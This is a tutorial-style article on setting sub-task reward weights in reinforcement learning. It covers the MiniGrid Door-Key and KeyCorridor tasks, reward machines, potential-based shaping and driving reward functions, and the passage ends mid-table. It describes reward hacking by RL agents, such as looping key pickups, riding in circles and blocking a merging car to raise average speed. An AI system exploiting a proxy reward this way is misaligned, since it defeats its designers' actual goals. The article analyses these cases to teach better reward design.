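# Setting the size of sub-task rewards in reinforcement learning: why hand-tuned weights go wrong and how to calibrate them

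## Rewards, sub-tasks and the numbers left to the designer

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The designer writes the reward function, which is the rule that produces this number. The agent chooses its actions according to a rule called the policy, and training changes the policy to maximize the total reward. Most tasks worth automating have several parts. A driving agent should arrive quickly, avoid collisions and give its passengers a smooth ride, so its reward function needs a term for each of these goals, and each term needs a reward weight that sets how much it counts. Designers usually set these weights by hand and with little guidance. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*,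 Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) found that the field's standard textbook has only four paragraphs on designing a reward for a task with no known performance measure.

Over a whole run, the agent maximises the return, a sum of rewards in which later ones count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the first step, r₁ the reward for the next, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps adds about 0.37 to the return; at γ = 0.9 it adds less than 0.0001. Chance can affect a run, so the agent tries to maximize the expected return, which is the average over many runs. A policy that achieves this is called optimal, but it is optimal only for the numbers the designer supplied. The designer judges success by a different score, the task measure, and a policy with a very high return can do badly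 on it.

### The Door-Key task

MiniGrid is a collection of small grid worlds that researchers use as test problems. In one of them, Door-Key, a wall with a locked door divides the grid. *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) breaks the task into three sub-tasks in a fixed order: fetch the key, open the door while carrying the key, and walk to the goal tile. Zhou and Li (2021) used an 8 × 8 version in *Programmatic Reward Design by Example*. Their agent sees at most the 7 × 7 tiles in front of it, and walls and doors can block part of that view.

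Under the default reward, an agent that reaches the goal gets 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ step limit) and an agent that fails gets 0, according to the Farama Foundation's official documentation page, *Door Key*. A quick success is therefore worth nearly 1, and a success on the last permitted step is worth 0.1. An agent that finds the key, unlocks the door and runs out of time one tile short of the goal gets 0, the same as an agent that spent the whole run turning on the spot.

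Researchers call such a reward sparse because the agent receives it only on completion. According to the documentation, this sparsity makes the task difficult for classical algorithms. An untrained agent moves more or less at random, and it has to complete all three sub-tasks in order before it receives a nonzero reward. The obvious remedy is a dense reward, which the agent also receives for intermediate steps, such as picking up the key and opening the door. The designer then has to choose how large the reward for each step should be.

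### Weighted sums

The simplest way to combine several aims is to add them up. The designer chooses n quantities to measure at each step, f₁ to fₙ, gives each one a weight, and sets

r = w₁·f₁ + w₂·f₂ + … + wₙ·fₙ

Rewards in autonomous driving usually take this linear form, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) confirms. Knox and colleagues wrote to researchers in the field to ask how they had arrived at their rewards. The replies covered eight publications, and in every case the researchers had started with a linear function and then revised its weights or terms by trial and error.

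Weights work as exchange rates. Suppose a designer pays +1 for each kilometre of progress and −100 for each collision. One crash then cancels exactly 100 kilometres of driving, whether or not the designer ever thought of it that way. The same rates apply to a whole run, because the return is itself a sum:

G = w₁·F₁ + w₂·F₂ + … + wₙ·Fₙ

where each F is the discounted total of the matching f. So a run boils down to n totals, and the weights alone settle which of two runs scores higher. If the designer doubles every weight, every return doubles and the ranking of runs stays as it was. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, draw the consequence: only the direction of the list of weights matters, so n weights amount to n − 1 real choices. (Learning algorithms can still react to the overall size of rewards, which is a separate problem.)

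A plain sum of sub-task rewards still has weights, all equal to 1, so the units determine how much each reward counts. Measuring progress in kilometres instead of metres, for example, makes it count a thousand times less. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists plain summation among the main limitations of driving rewards. Explicit weights at least let the designer express priorities, but the same review finds no intuitive guidelines for balancing the objectives.

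A weighted sum of what happens at the current step also has no memory. It can reward picking up the key, but it can't reward only the first pickup, or treat a pickup before the door is open differently from one after. To do either, the reward function needs some record of the past.

### Reward machines, formulas and programs

A reward machine keeps the record as a position in a diagram. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define the simple version with five ingredients:

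- a finite set of stages, U
- a starting stage, u₀
- a set of final stages, F
- a function δᵤ that takes the current stage and the events of the current step, and gives the next stage
- a function δᵣ that takes the same two inputs and gives a reward

*Reward Machines* gives the example of an office robot that should deliver coffee without breaking the decorations. The reward machine starts in stage u₀ and moves to u₁ when the robot reaches the coffee. In either stage, stepping on a decoration ends the run with a reward of 0. In u₁, reaching the office ends the run with a reward of 1. Walking into the office thus earns 1 after the robot has collected coffee and nothing before, although the robot makes the same movement on the same tile. To act well, the robot has to take account of both its place in the building and the machine's current stage. The paper also notes that a finite set of stages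 cannot keep an unlimited count, such as how many times the robot has visited a tile.

A Door-Key machine would have four stages (no key, key in hand, door unlocked, finished) and a reward value on each of the three moves between them. Values of 0, 0 and 1 make the reward sparse, much like the default, while values of 0.2, 0.3 and 1 make it denser with the same stages and moves.

Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time, is another way to write down an order. With F for "eventually", the Door-Key task becomes

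F(key and F(unlock and F(goal)))

or in words: at some point the agent has the key, at or after that point it unlocks the door, and at or after that it reaches the goal. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) contrasts the two formats. Logic describes what should happen, while a reward machine describes how to reward the agent. Logic can also express conditions on endless runs, which reward machines cannot. Yet a run either satisfies a formula or fails to, and there are no amounts anywhere in it. Someone has to add them when turning the formula into rewards. Zhou and Li observe that many logic-based methods give a distinctive payment only to the moves that complete the task and treat all other moves alike, which brings the sparse reward back.

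They propose writing the reward function as a short program with the reward amounts left blank. They call the unfinished program a sketch, a term from research on automatic programming, and each blank a hole. The program takes the record of the run so far as input. A helper function labels the latest step with an event, and the program looks up the reward for that event. The Door-Key sketch has five holes.

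| Hole | Event | When the payment applies |
|---|---|---|
| ?1 | Reach the goal | Always |
| ?2 | Unlock the door | Always |
| ?3 | Close the door | Unless the accumulated penalties would outweigh ?2 |
| ?4 | Pick up the key | Depends on whether the agent has already unlocked the door |
| ?5 | Drop the key | Only before the agent has unlocked the door |

The entry for closing the door uses a rule that a weighted sum cannot express. The program multiplies the number of times the agent has closed the door so far by ?3, adds ?2, and stops the penalty if the result is negative. Zhou and Li included this rule because an agent early in training stumbles around near the door, and heavy penalties there could teach it to stay away permanently. The holes now appear in a condition as well as in the reward amounts, so the reward is no longer a linear function of the holes' values.

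### Structure and amounts

The sketch fixes which events count, and how the payment for one event depends on what came before. Its author could do that much from common sense. Zhou and Li also let the designer state relations between the holes, such as these:

- ?1 is at least as large as any other amount.
- ?2 is at least as large as ?3, ?4 and ?5.
- ?3 is zero or negative.
- ?4 and ?5 together come to zero or less, so that the agent cannot profit from picking up and dropping the key over and over.

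A person's knowledge of the task goes about this far, and it leaves the sizes of the rewards largely open. For example, ?1 to ?5 could be 10, 1, −1, 0.5 and −0.5, or they could be 10, 9, −9, 8 and −8. Both sets satisfy all the relations, and nothing in the sketch favours one over the other. Without discounting, a clean run to the goal earns 11.5 under the first set, with 87% coming from the goal itself. It earns 27 under the second, with only 37% coming from the goal.

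In later work, the same researchers changed structure and amounts separately on KeyCorridor, a harder MiniGrid task. The agent must search rooms for a hidden key, unlock another room, and drop the key so that it can pick up a target object. Zhou and Li (2022), in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machine*, began with an ordinary reward machine and eight hand-picked amounts: 1 for the target, 0.5 and 0.1 for some intermediate events, −0.1 for some wasteful ones, and 0 for the rest. After five million steps the agents had achieved nothing. The agents did better when the researchers kept the amounts but added counts of past events, and conditions on those counts, to the structure. Performance rose again when they kept the new structure and changed just two of the eight amounts, one from 0 to 0.1 and the other from 0.1 to 0. One pair of edits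 on one task cannot show how often such small changes matter, but it does show that performance can still be improved when the structure is sensible and the amounts look sensible.

Other researchers have built systems that learn the stages of a reward machine from an agent's experience, but Zhou and Li note that people still assign the rewards by hand.

### What better weights cannot repair

Adjusting the weights can't fix some faults in a reward function, such as a wrong choice of what to reward. Knox and colleagues give the example of a driving reward function that rewards progress but has no term for passenger experience. An agent trained on it may accelerate and brake harshly, because passenger experience has no effect on its reward.

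Even when the list is right, a measure on it can be wrong. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes a simulation of cars merging onto a highway. The aim was short commutes, but the reward measured average speed. Larger policy networks learned to stop the merging car so that the many cars already on the highway never had to slow down. Average speed rose, but the average commute grew longer because the merging car stayed on the ramp. A measure can also cover too little. A city that monitors speeds only on highways may push congestion onto local streets.

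Misweighting is the remaining fault, and the only one that calibration can fix. Pan and colleagues define it as occurring when the training reward and the true reward cover the same aims but differ on their relative importance. In their traffic example, the true reward combines commute time with acceleration, which stands in for carbon emissions. A designer who gives acceleration too small a weight undervalues emissions, even with the right aims and the right measures.

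Wrong terms and wrong weights can be hard to tell apart. A missing term is the same as a term with weight zero. Duplicated terms also distort the proportions. In an example from Knox and colleagues, separate penalties for collisions and repair costs penalize the agent twice for the same dented car. A workable test is whether some set of weights on the existing terms would produce the intended behaviour. If so, the fault lies in the weights. Shi and Knox's design procedure separates choosing terms from setting weights. The designer first asks why each objective matters until only fundamental ones remain ("avoid traffic" becomes "minimize time"), then finds something measurable for each, such as trip duration in seconds, and fits the weights last.

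The "right amount" means different things in different tasks. In driving, speed and safety both matter for their own sake, and the correct weights reflect how much of one people would give up for the other. In Door-Key, picking up the key and unlocking the door matter only as steps toward the goal. Rewards for these steps are reward shaping, extra rewards meant to speed up learning, so they have no true value to match. The best amounts for ?2 and ?4 are those that get the agent to the goal after the least training, provided that going to the goal still earns the highest total reward.

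## How wrong weights change which behaviour scores best

Reward weights set how much success on one sub-task makes up for failure on another. Training pushes the agent toward whatever behaviour earns the highest return, even if it relies on a trade-off the designer didn't intend.

### The key loop in numbers

In Door-Key, the loophole that Zhou and Li warn of is repeatedly picking up and dropping the key. To see how much reward this can earn, suppose that reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, picking up the key gives 0.1, dropping it gives −0.05, and nothing else gives any reward. The discount factor is 0.99, and the goal is 20 steps away when the agent first picks up the key.

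Counting from that first pickup, an agent that goes straight to the goal earns

0.1 + 0.99²⁰ × 1 ≈ 0.92

An agent that stays put picks up the key at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, and drops it at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on. One round earns 0.1 − 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0505. Each round starts two steps after the one before, so it is worth 0.99² = 0.9801 times as much, and the endless series adds up to

0.0505 ÷ (1 − 0.9801) ≈ 2.54

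The loop scores almost three times as high as finishing the task. A better learning algorithm would not help, because it would only find the loop sooner.

Raising the drop penalty above about 0.083 would make finishing worth more than the loop, which is worth (0.1 − 0.99d) ÷ 0.0199 with a penalty of d. Raising the goal reward to about 3 would also work. But both thresholds depend on the distance to the goal. If the goal is 100 steps away, finishing is worth only 0.47 and the drop penalty has to exceed 0.092. A penalty of 0.085 tuned on a small grid would therefore bring the loop back in a larger one.

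Training runs usually have a step limit, which makes the problem harder to spot. Suppose the run ends 100 steps after the first pickup. With the original penalty of 0.05, looping until the limit earns about 1.61, while looping for 80 steps and then walking to the goal earns about 1.81. The highest-scoring policy therefore wastes most of the run but still reaches the goal, so a designer who looked only at the 100% success rate would miss the looping.

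### Relations between the holes

Zhou and Li guard against the loop with an inequality between two of the holes. Their full list for the Door-Key sketch adds a fifth relation, on door toggling, to the four already mentioned:

| Relation | Stated purpose |
|---|---|
| ?1 ≥ every other hole | Reward reaching the goal |
| ?2 ≥ ?3, ?4 and ?5 | Reward unlocking the door |
| ?4 + ?5 ≤ 0 | Penalize dropping an unused key |
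| ?3 ≤ 0 | Penalize closing the door |
| ?3 + ?2 ≤ 0 | Penalize door toggling mildly |

With a pickup reward of 0.1, the third relation requires a drop penalty of at least 0.1. At exactly 0.1, each round of picking up and dropping the key still earns 0.001, because the penalty comes one step after the reward and is discounted more. Repeating the loop forever earns about 0.05. An agent that picks up the key once and keeps it earns 0.1 from the pickup alone, so it outscores the loop at any distance from the goal.

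KeyCorridor, their harder task with a hidden key, has two loops of this kind. Before the agent has used the key, picking it up earns a reward, so dropping it must carry a penalty at least as large. Once the agent has unlocked the room, it needs its hands free, so dropping the key earns a reward and picking it up again must carry a penalty at least as large. The sketch also rewards the agent for opening doors during its search, which could create a third loop. Instead of adding a penalty here, Zhou and Li have the program record which doors the agent has already opened and stop rewarding new ones when the accumulated door rewards would rival the reward for finding the key.

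If a designer makes every penalty huge to prevent loops, the agent may learn to avoid a task before it becomes skilled at it. Suppose the goal is worth 1, and a half-trained agent that approaches the door reaches the goal one time in ten and closes the door an average of three times per visit. Ignoring discounting and the other rewards, the expected return from a visit is 0.1 − 3c, where c is the penalty for each closing. At c = 0.1, this is −0.2, while staying on the far side of the room scores 0. A skilled agent never closes the door and scores 1 at any value of c, so the penalty doesn't change the best policy. But the half-trained agent learns from the results it gets now, so it learns to stay away from the door.

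The sketch's cap on this penalty limits the damage. With ?2 = 1 and ?3 = −0.25, the first four closings each incur a penalty of 0.25, and later ones incur none.

The last relation in the table, ?3 + ?2 ≤ 0, does not fit this purpose. Zhou and Li describe it as a limit on the penalty, but it makes the penalty at least as large as the unlocking reward. It would also disable the penalty almost completely. With ?2 = 1 and ?3 = −2, the program computes −2 + 1 = −1 at the first closing and, because the result is negative, applies no penalty. The opposite inequality, ?3 + ?2 ≥ 0, matches both the description and the program, so the printed sign is probably a mistake. Anyone reusing the constraints would need to reverse the inequality.

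### Changes that leave the best policy alone

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which policy is best, so it cannot make finishing score higher than the key loop. When every reward is ten times as large, the loop earns 25.4 and finishing earns 9.2.

Extra rewards along the way are riskier. The standard cautionary example is *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), which trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. The first experiments rewarded the agent for driving toward the goal and did not penalize it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it collected rewards on one half of each circle and lost nothing on the other.

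The lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives an example with a row of four positions leading to a goal. Each move along the row gives a reward of −1, and the final move into the goal gives 100. Adding a bonus of 3 for every move toward the goal makes a forward move worth +2, while a backward move is still worth −1. The agent therefore gains 1 each time it steps forward and back. Because the example has no discounting, an agent that repeats this long enough will collect more than 100.

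The lecture presents the solution that Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, published a year after the bicycle paper. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which should be higher for states closer to success. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping. In the row of positions, the potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9. A forward move still gets a bonus of 3, but a backward move now gets an extra penalty of 3. Going forward and back earns 2 − 4 = −2, the same as without shaping.

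The same cancellation happens on every route. Over a run of T steps, the discounted extra rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s₂), and so on down the line. Only the two ends survive:

γᵀ × Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

The agent does not control the first state. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) explain in *Calculus on MDPs* that the last state's term shrinks to zero on an endless run if the potentials are bounded. In tasks that end, the designer can remove this term by giving final states a potential of zero. Every policy's return then changes by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Around a loop, the extra rewards add up to what the agent would have received by standing still for as many steps, which is zero without discounting.

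Applied to the key, this settles the price of dropping it. Let the potential be 0 without the key and φ with it. Then:

- picking up the key pays γφ
- dropping it pays −φ
- each step spent holding it pays γφ − φ, which is slightly negative
- reaching the goal with it takes back φ, because the final state has potential 0

For a pickup reward of 0.1 at γ = 0.99, φ has to be 0.101, so the penalty is 0.101 for dropping the key and 0.001 per step for holding it. Picking up the key and then dropping it earns 0.1 − 0.99 × 0.101 = 0. The pickup reward determines the drop penalty, so the designer chooses one number instead of two. By the time the agent reaches the goal, the penalties have fully cancelled the pickup reward. Zhou and Li's looser relation, ?4 + ?5 ≤ 0, prevents the agent from gaining reward by repeatedly picking up and dropping the key, but lets it keep the pickup reward.

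Klassen gives a second proof that considers each action separately. Shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action there stays best. Wiewiora (2011) explains in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that this shaping has the same effect on learning as starting the agent with different estimates of each action's value.

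Ng and colleagues also proved that if a designer adds rewards in any other form, the best policy changes in some environments. Jenner and colleagues showed that this remains true even when the designer knows that certain moves are impossible, as long as the agent can control where it goes next. Other amounts can still work in a particular task. A drop penalty of 0.09 does not have the potential-based form, but finishing still scores best with it when the goal is 20 steps away, though this is not guaranteed in another grid.

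### Adding a constant to every step

Adding the same constant to the reward at every step can change which behaviour scores best if the agent can affect how long a run lasts, because the constant adds more to longer runs. If every run has the same length, the ranking stays the same, as it does in utility theory (the study of how to score outcomes consistently) when you add the same constant to every outcome.

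Take Door-Key with a safe drop penalty and add a bonus of c to every step. Reaching the goal still pays 1, but it ends the run and cuts off all later bonuses. At γ = 0.99, those are worth

0.99c + 0.99²c + 0.99³c + … = 99c

So reaching the goal earns more than standing still only if the per-step bonus c is less than 1/99, or about 0.0101. If c is 0.02, an agent that picks up the key and then stands still forever earns 2.1, while one that walks to the goal earns about 1.3.

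Many rewards for good conduct come close to rewarding an agent just for existing. In a bicycle example from a Brown University lecture (2024), the agent earns one reward for keeping its balance and another for reaching the goal. The balancing rewards can add up to more than the goal reward. Riding in circles may then be the best policy if turning toward the goal risks a fall.

A negative constant has the reverse effect. A small penalty per step encourages the agent to finish quickly, but it also makes any other way of ending the run more attractive, such as crashing in a driving task.

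### How much driving per crash

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving to see what exchange rates researchers had used. They reconstructed ten of the reward functions in detail, usually with help from the researchers who wrote them, and then applied eight sanity checks. A reward function that fails any of the first five has a flaw, and failing one of the last three is a warning sign.

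| Check | What it looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a style of driving, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | 13 of 19 used shaping; none of the 8 examined in detail discussed a guarantee |
| 2. Preference order | Two runs that people would rank the other way round | 7 of 9 scored a crash above staying parked |
| 3. Risk tolerance | The crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same | 9 of 9 accepted more crashes than a drunk teenager would cause |
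| 4. Loopholes | Bad habits in trained agents that the reward encourages | Nothing catastrophic; one racing agent clung to the centre of the track |
| 5. Missing terms | Outcomes that matter but earn or cost nothing | 10 of 10 lacked at least one |
| 6. Redundant terms | Outcomes that count twice | No count |
| 7. Trial and error | Rewards that researchers tuned until the agent behaved well | 8 of 8 that described their process |
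| 8. Incomplete description | Missing details such as the discount factor or time limit | 9 of 10 |

The second and third checks test the weights most directly. For the second, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well but crashes halfway to its destination with a clearly better outcome, a car that never leaves its parking space.

The reward function published with CARLA, an open driving simulator, adds 1 for each metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 for a crash that destroys the car, which cancels only 0.02 millimetres of progress. On a one-kilometre route, a car that crashes scores 501, including small terms for speed and for leaving the lane, while a parked car scores 0. The reward function from a system called CIRL subtracts 100 for hitting a vehicle or pedestrian but adds the car's speed in km/h ten times a second. At 60 km/h, the car regains the 100 in a sixth of a second.

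Despite these numbers, an agent that can avoid a crash still has a good reason to do so, because a crash also ends the run. In the CARLA example, a car that crashes loses the 500 or so points it would have earned on the rest of the route. But with these weights, leaving the car parked never scores better than driving it, however often it crashes, so the return can't be used to tell whether a policy is too dangerous to use.

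Two of the nine reward functions did rank the parked car above the crash. For these, the third check asks how many crashes they would accept. Let p be the share of trips that succeed, with the rest ending in a crash. Driving and staying parked score the same when

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

One of the two comes from work on crossing intersections. It charges 0.01 for every step of 0.2 seconds, charges 10 for a collision and pays 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues estimated, without discounting, that a successful crossing takes four seconds and scores 0.8. A car that waits out the 20-second limit scores −1, and a car that crashes halfway scores −10.1. That gives

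p = (−1 + 10.1) ÷ (0.8 + 10.1) ≈ 0.835

or about five successful crossings for every crash. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, and the crash adds half a crossing, so the car drives roughly 0.11 km per crash. Any policy that crashes less often than that scores higher than not driving at all.

The other reward function, from a system called LeTS-Drive, sets the strictest standard of the nine, at about 1 km per crash. Knox and colleagues estimate that a car could meet this standard while crashing 2000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17.

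The comparison is rough because the estimates rest on assumed speeds and route lengths, and a kilometre of intersections is more dangerous than a kilometre of ordinary road. But no plausible correction for road type would close a gap of 2000 to 1. The same arithmetic can convert an acceptable crash rate into a weight. To require 2000 km per crash in the intersection task, the designer would have to raise the collision penalty from 10 to about 180,000, a number few people would reach by intuition, while keeping the reward for crossing at 1.

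The step charge matters here too, because it adds up over time. With the same weights but a time limit of 60 seconds instead of 20, the parked car would score −3, and driving would score at least as well as parking even with a crash every 47 metres or so. With a limit above 202 seconds, the parked car would score lower than the crashing one.

If the collision penalty is very large, an agent that drives badly may correctly learn not to drive, and then it never improves, like the half-trained agent that avoids the door. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this risk but argue against a permanently low penalty, because the right penalty for the task doesn't depend on how well the agent currently drives, even though the right penalty for learning does. They suggest starting with a better policy, or raising the collision weight to its true value as the agent improves.

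They also propose expressing every outcome in money, so that the exchange rates come from outside the task. Government agencies already put a price on small changes in the risk of death, and the US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million per statistical life, but comfort and obedience to traffic law are harder to price.

### Trade-offs that no weights select

In the cases so far, a better set of weights would have solved the problem, but sometimes no such set exists. Suppose an agent can learn only three driving policies, and the designer scores each from 0 to 10 on speed and on comfort.

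| Policy | Speed | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 |
| Gentle | 0 | 10 |

The designer wants the balanced policy. Let the weight on speed be w and the weight on comfort be 1 − w. The balanced policy scores 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4 for every w. The fast policy scores 10w and the gentle one scores 10(1 − w). At least one of these is always 5 or more, so the balanced policy never wins. At w = 0.5 the two extremes tie, and a small change to w in either direction makes the agent switch entirely to one of them. A designer tuning by hand would see the behaviour jump from one extreme to the other and might keep looking for a weight that produces the balanced policy, though none exists.

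On a graph of speed against comfort, a straight line from the fast policy to the gentle one passes through the point (5, 5), and the balanced policy lies below it. Only policies on the outer edge of the plotted points can score highest under a weighted sum. If the balanced policy scored 6 on both measures, it would lie beyond the line and score highest for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

The weighted sum is defensible if only averages matter. Flipping a coin before each trip to choose between fast and gentle gives an average of 5 on both measures, which beats 4. But a passenger takes one trip at a time, and half of those trips would have no comfort.

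Weighted sums also don't reflect which outcomes occur together. Knox and colleagues mention a designer who counts a trip as a success only if the car arrives and has no collision. One car might arrive safely on half its trips and crash without arriving on the other half. A second might stay parked half the time and arrive after a collision the other half. Both cars arrive on half their trips and avoid collisions on half, so any weights on arrival and collisions give them equal scores. By the designer's standard, the first car succeeds half the time and the second never does.

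Rewarding progress toward the destination causes a similar problem. Knox and colleagues compare a ride service that always drops passengers off halfway with one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Rewarding each kilometre equally gives both services the same score, but the researchers would much rather commute with the second.

In these cases the designer has to change the form of the reward. For example, if the reward at the end of a run were the lower of the two scores, the balanced driving policy would get 4 and the extremes 0. A reward program can do this because it keeps a record of the run. The designer can also put off combining the scores. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mannion, Devlin and colleagues) uses rewards that are lists of numbers, one for each objective. Knox and colleagues note that such methods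 can let designers choose the trade-off after training, which suits goals whose importance shifts over time, such as saving fuel when its price keeps changing.

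## How sub-task weights speed up or slow down learning

Even when a reward function ranks the intended behaviour first, the agent has to find that behaviour by trial and error, and the weights affect how long this takes. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) measured this effect on a small grid with a goal, a patch of lava and moves that sometimes slip sideways. The researchers generated about ten million random reward functions and kept the 5,000 or so that made the same target policy optimal. They trained agents on each one for 10,000 steps and counted the steps at which the agent's preferred action matched the target policy. The counts differed widely between reward functions.

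### How rewards guide exploration

An agent can learn only from rewards it happens to receive. Suppose an untrained agent in Door-Key finds the key in one run out of ten, opens the door in one out of ten of those runs, and reaches the goal in one out of ten of those. If only the goal earns a reward, the agent waits about 1000 runs for its first one. If picking up the key and opening the door also earn rewards, the first wait is about ten runs. Once the agent fetches the key reliably, it needs about ten more runs to open the door, and once it does that reliably, about another ten to reach the goal. Practising each step also takes time, but the waits add up to about 30 runs instead of multiplying to 1000.

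A penalty can also guide exploration. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates the return from each action in each state and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. If all estimates start at zero and only the goal gives a reward, they stay at zero until the agent reaches the goal by chance. If every step gives a reward of -1, the estimate for each action the agent tries drops below zero, so the agent favors untried actions and explores more of the environment. Sowerby and colleagues cite a 1993 analysis by Koenig and Simmons, who found that learning time could grow exponentially with the number of states under the goal reward, whereas under the step penalty it grew at most in proportion to the number of actions times the square of the number of states.

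The weights also affect how easily the agent can tell a good action from a bad one. The action gap is the difference in return between the best action and the second best. Sowerby and colleagues calculated this gap for a corridor of 60 positions with a discount factor of 0.95. At the far end, 59 steps from the goal, a wasted step delays a goal reward of 1, which reduces the return by 0.05 × 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0024. With a penalty of 1 per step, a wasted step adds one more penalty at the end of the run, which reduces the return by 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485. Walking straight to the goal is best in both cases, but the gap is 20 times as large with the penalty, so small errors in the agent's estimates are less likely to make the wrong action look best. The agents did learn faster with the penalty.

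Intermediate rewards can also slow learning by keeping the agent at a partial success. Once an agent has a dependable source of reward, it mostly repeats the actions that produced it instead of trying new ones. In *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021) trained Q-learning agents on a small Pacman game, which the agent wins by eating all the food pellets before a ghost catches it. They fixed the rewards for winning and losing at 10 and −10, and varied the other two rewards.

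| Reward per pellet | Reward per step survived | Wins after 500 runs | After 1000 | After 2500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 96.0% |
| 1 | 0 | 33.0% | 78.0% | 98.4% |
| 10 | 0 | 57.8% | 93.6% | 97.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.9% | 2.5% | 12.9% |

The pellet reward greatly sped up early learning, and a larger one sped it up more, but all three agents without a survival reward ended up winning almost every game. The agent with a survival reward concentrated on dodging the ghost and usually got caught in the end. Ten steps of survival earn as much as a win, so this weight may also have changed which behaviour scores best, as the constant bonus for every step does. The experiment does not separate this effect from the weight's effect on learning speed.

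### Two difficulties in a three-stage task

Zhou and Li use a small diagram to explain why sizing these rewards is hard. The task starts in stage A and is complete in stage B, and stage C stands for some other event along the way. The agent can move from A straight to B with probability p₁, or from A to C with probability p₂ and then from C to B with probability p₄. (A further move, with probability p₃, does not matter here.) These probabilities depend on the environment and the agent's policy, and the designer doesn't know them.

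Suppose the agent chooses one of the two routes in each run, with p₁ = 0.01, p₂ = 0.5 and p₄ = 0.01. The direct route completes the task in 1% of the runs that use it. The detour through C does so in 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5% of the runs that use it, half as often.

If the designer rewards only completion, the first difficulty is that rewards are rare. An agent that splits its runs evenly between the two routes succeeds in 0.75% of them, so it waits about 133 runs for its first reward. Even after 1000 runs on each route, it can expect only about ten successes on one and five on the other, a difference that could easily be luck. *PlatoLTL* (2026), which trains agents on tasks written in temporal logic, notes that the reward in current methods typically signals only that the agent has satisfied or violated the whole task. According to the paper, learning robotic manipulation steps such as picking up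 and placing an object is infeasible without more guidance.

The second difficulty arises if the designer rewards every transition without knowing the environment. Suppose completion earns 1 and reaching C earns 0.1. Ignoring discounting, the two routes have these expected returns:

- direct route: 0.01 × 1 = 0.01
- detour: 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.005 × 1 = 0.055

The detour now scores more than five times as high, although it completes the task half as often. The agent also receives a reward on every second run instead of every hundredth, so it settles on the detour early. If x is the reward for reaching C, the detour scores higher whenever

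x > (p₁ − p₂p₄) ÷ p₂ = 0.005 ÷ 0.5 = 0.01

So even 2% of the completion reward would be too much. But if p₄ were 0.1, the detour would complete the task in 5% of runs, and a reward for reaching C would point the agent toward the better route. The diagram looks the same in both cases, so Zhou and Li also ask for expert demonstrations, which contain information about the routes that work.

An agent that keeps improving could eventually abandon the detour if the direct route becomes reliable enough. Zhou and Li are concerned about how many training runs the agent wastes before then.

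Potential-based shaping would stop the detour from becoming the best policy, but it would not necessarily prevent this waste. Wiewiora showed that it works like changing the agent's starting value estimates. A potential of 0.1 for C acts like a starting estimate of 0.1, ten times C's true value of 0.01. The detour looks better than the direct route until that estimate falls below 0.02. If each failed attempt from C lowers the estimate by 1%, this takes about 160 failures, or 320 runs. If stage C covers many positions, the agent may have to correct its estimate for each of them.

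*RECREG* (2026) tested an automatic method for adding potential-based shaping to reward machines, using a grid world called Colour Bomb. With one learning algorithm, the shaping made training slightly unstable and the agent settled on a worse policy. With another, the agent fell back on the safest possible policy and earned no reward at all. A variant called cycle-based shaping improved the results with both algorithms. The test used only one small environment, and other causes are possible, but it does show that shaping designed to preserve the best policy can prevent an agent from learning it.

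Zhai and colleagues proved a related result for environments without chance, where the agent can visit each sub-goal only once per run. They counted rounds of value iteration, a method that repeatedly recalculates the value of every state and carries information about a reward one step further back each round. In their example, the start is eight steps from the goal, so a reward only at the goal takes eight rounds to affect the agent's first choice. With rewards at two sub-goals no more than three steps apart, three rounds are enough. The agent still finds the shortest path if every route passes the same sub-goals in the same order. If different routes pass different sub-goals, it reaches the goal with less computation but may take a longer path.

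### Hand-set and random amounts

Zhou and Li's KeyCorridor comparison tests how much the reward amounts matter in practice. The table gives their two hand-picked sets of values. The holes are numbered differently from those in the Door-Key sketch.

| Values | ?1 | ?2 | ?3 | ?4 | ?5 | ?6 | ?7 | ?8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
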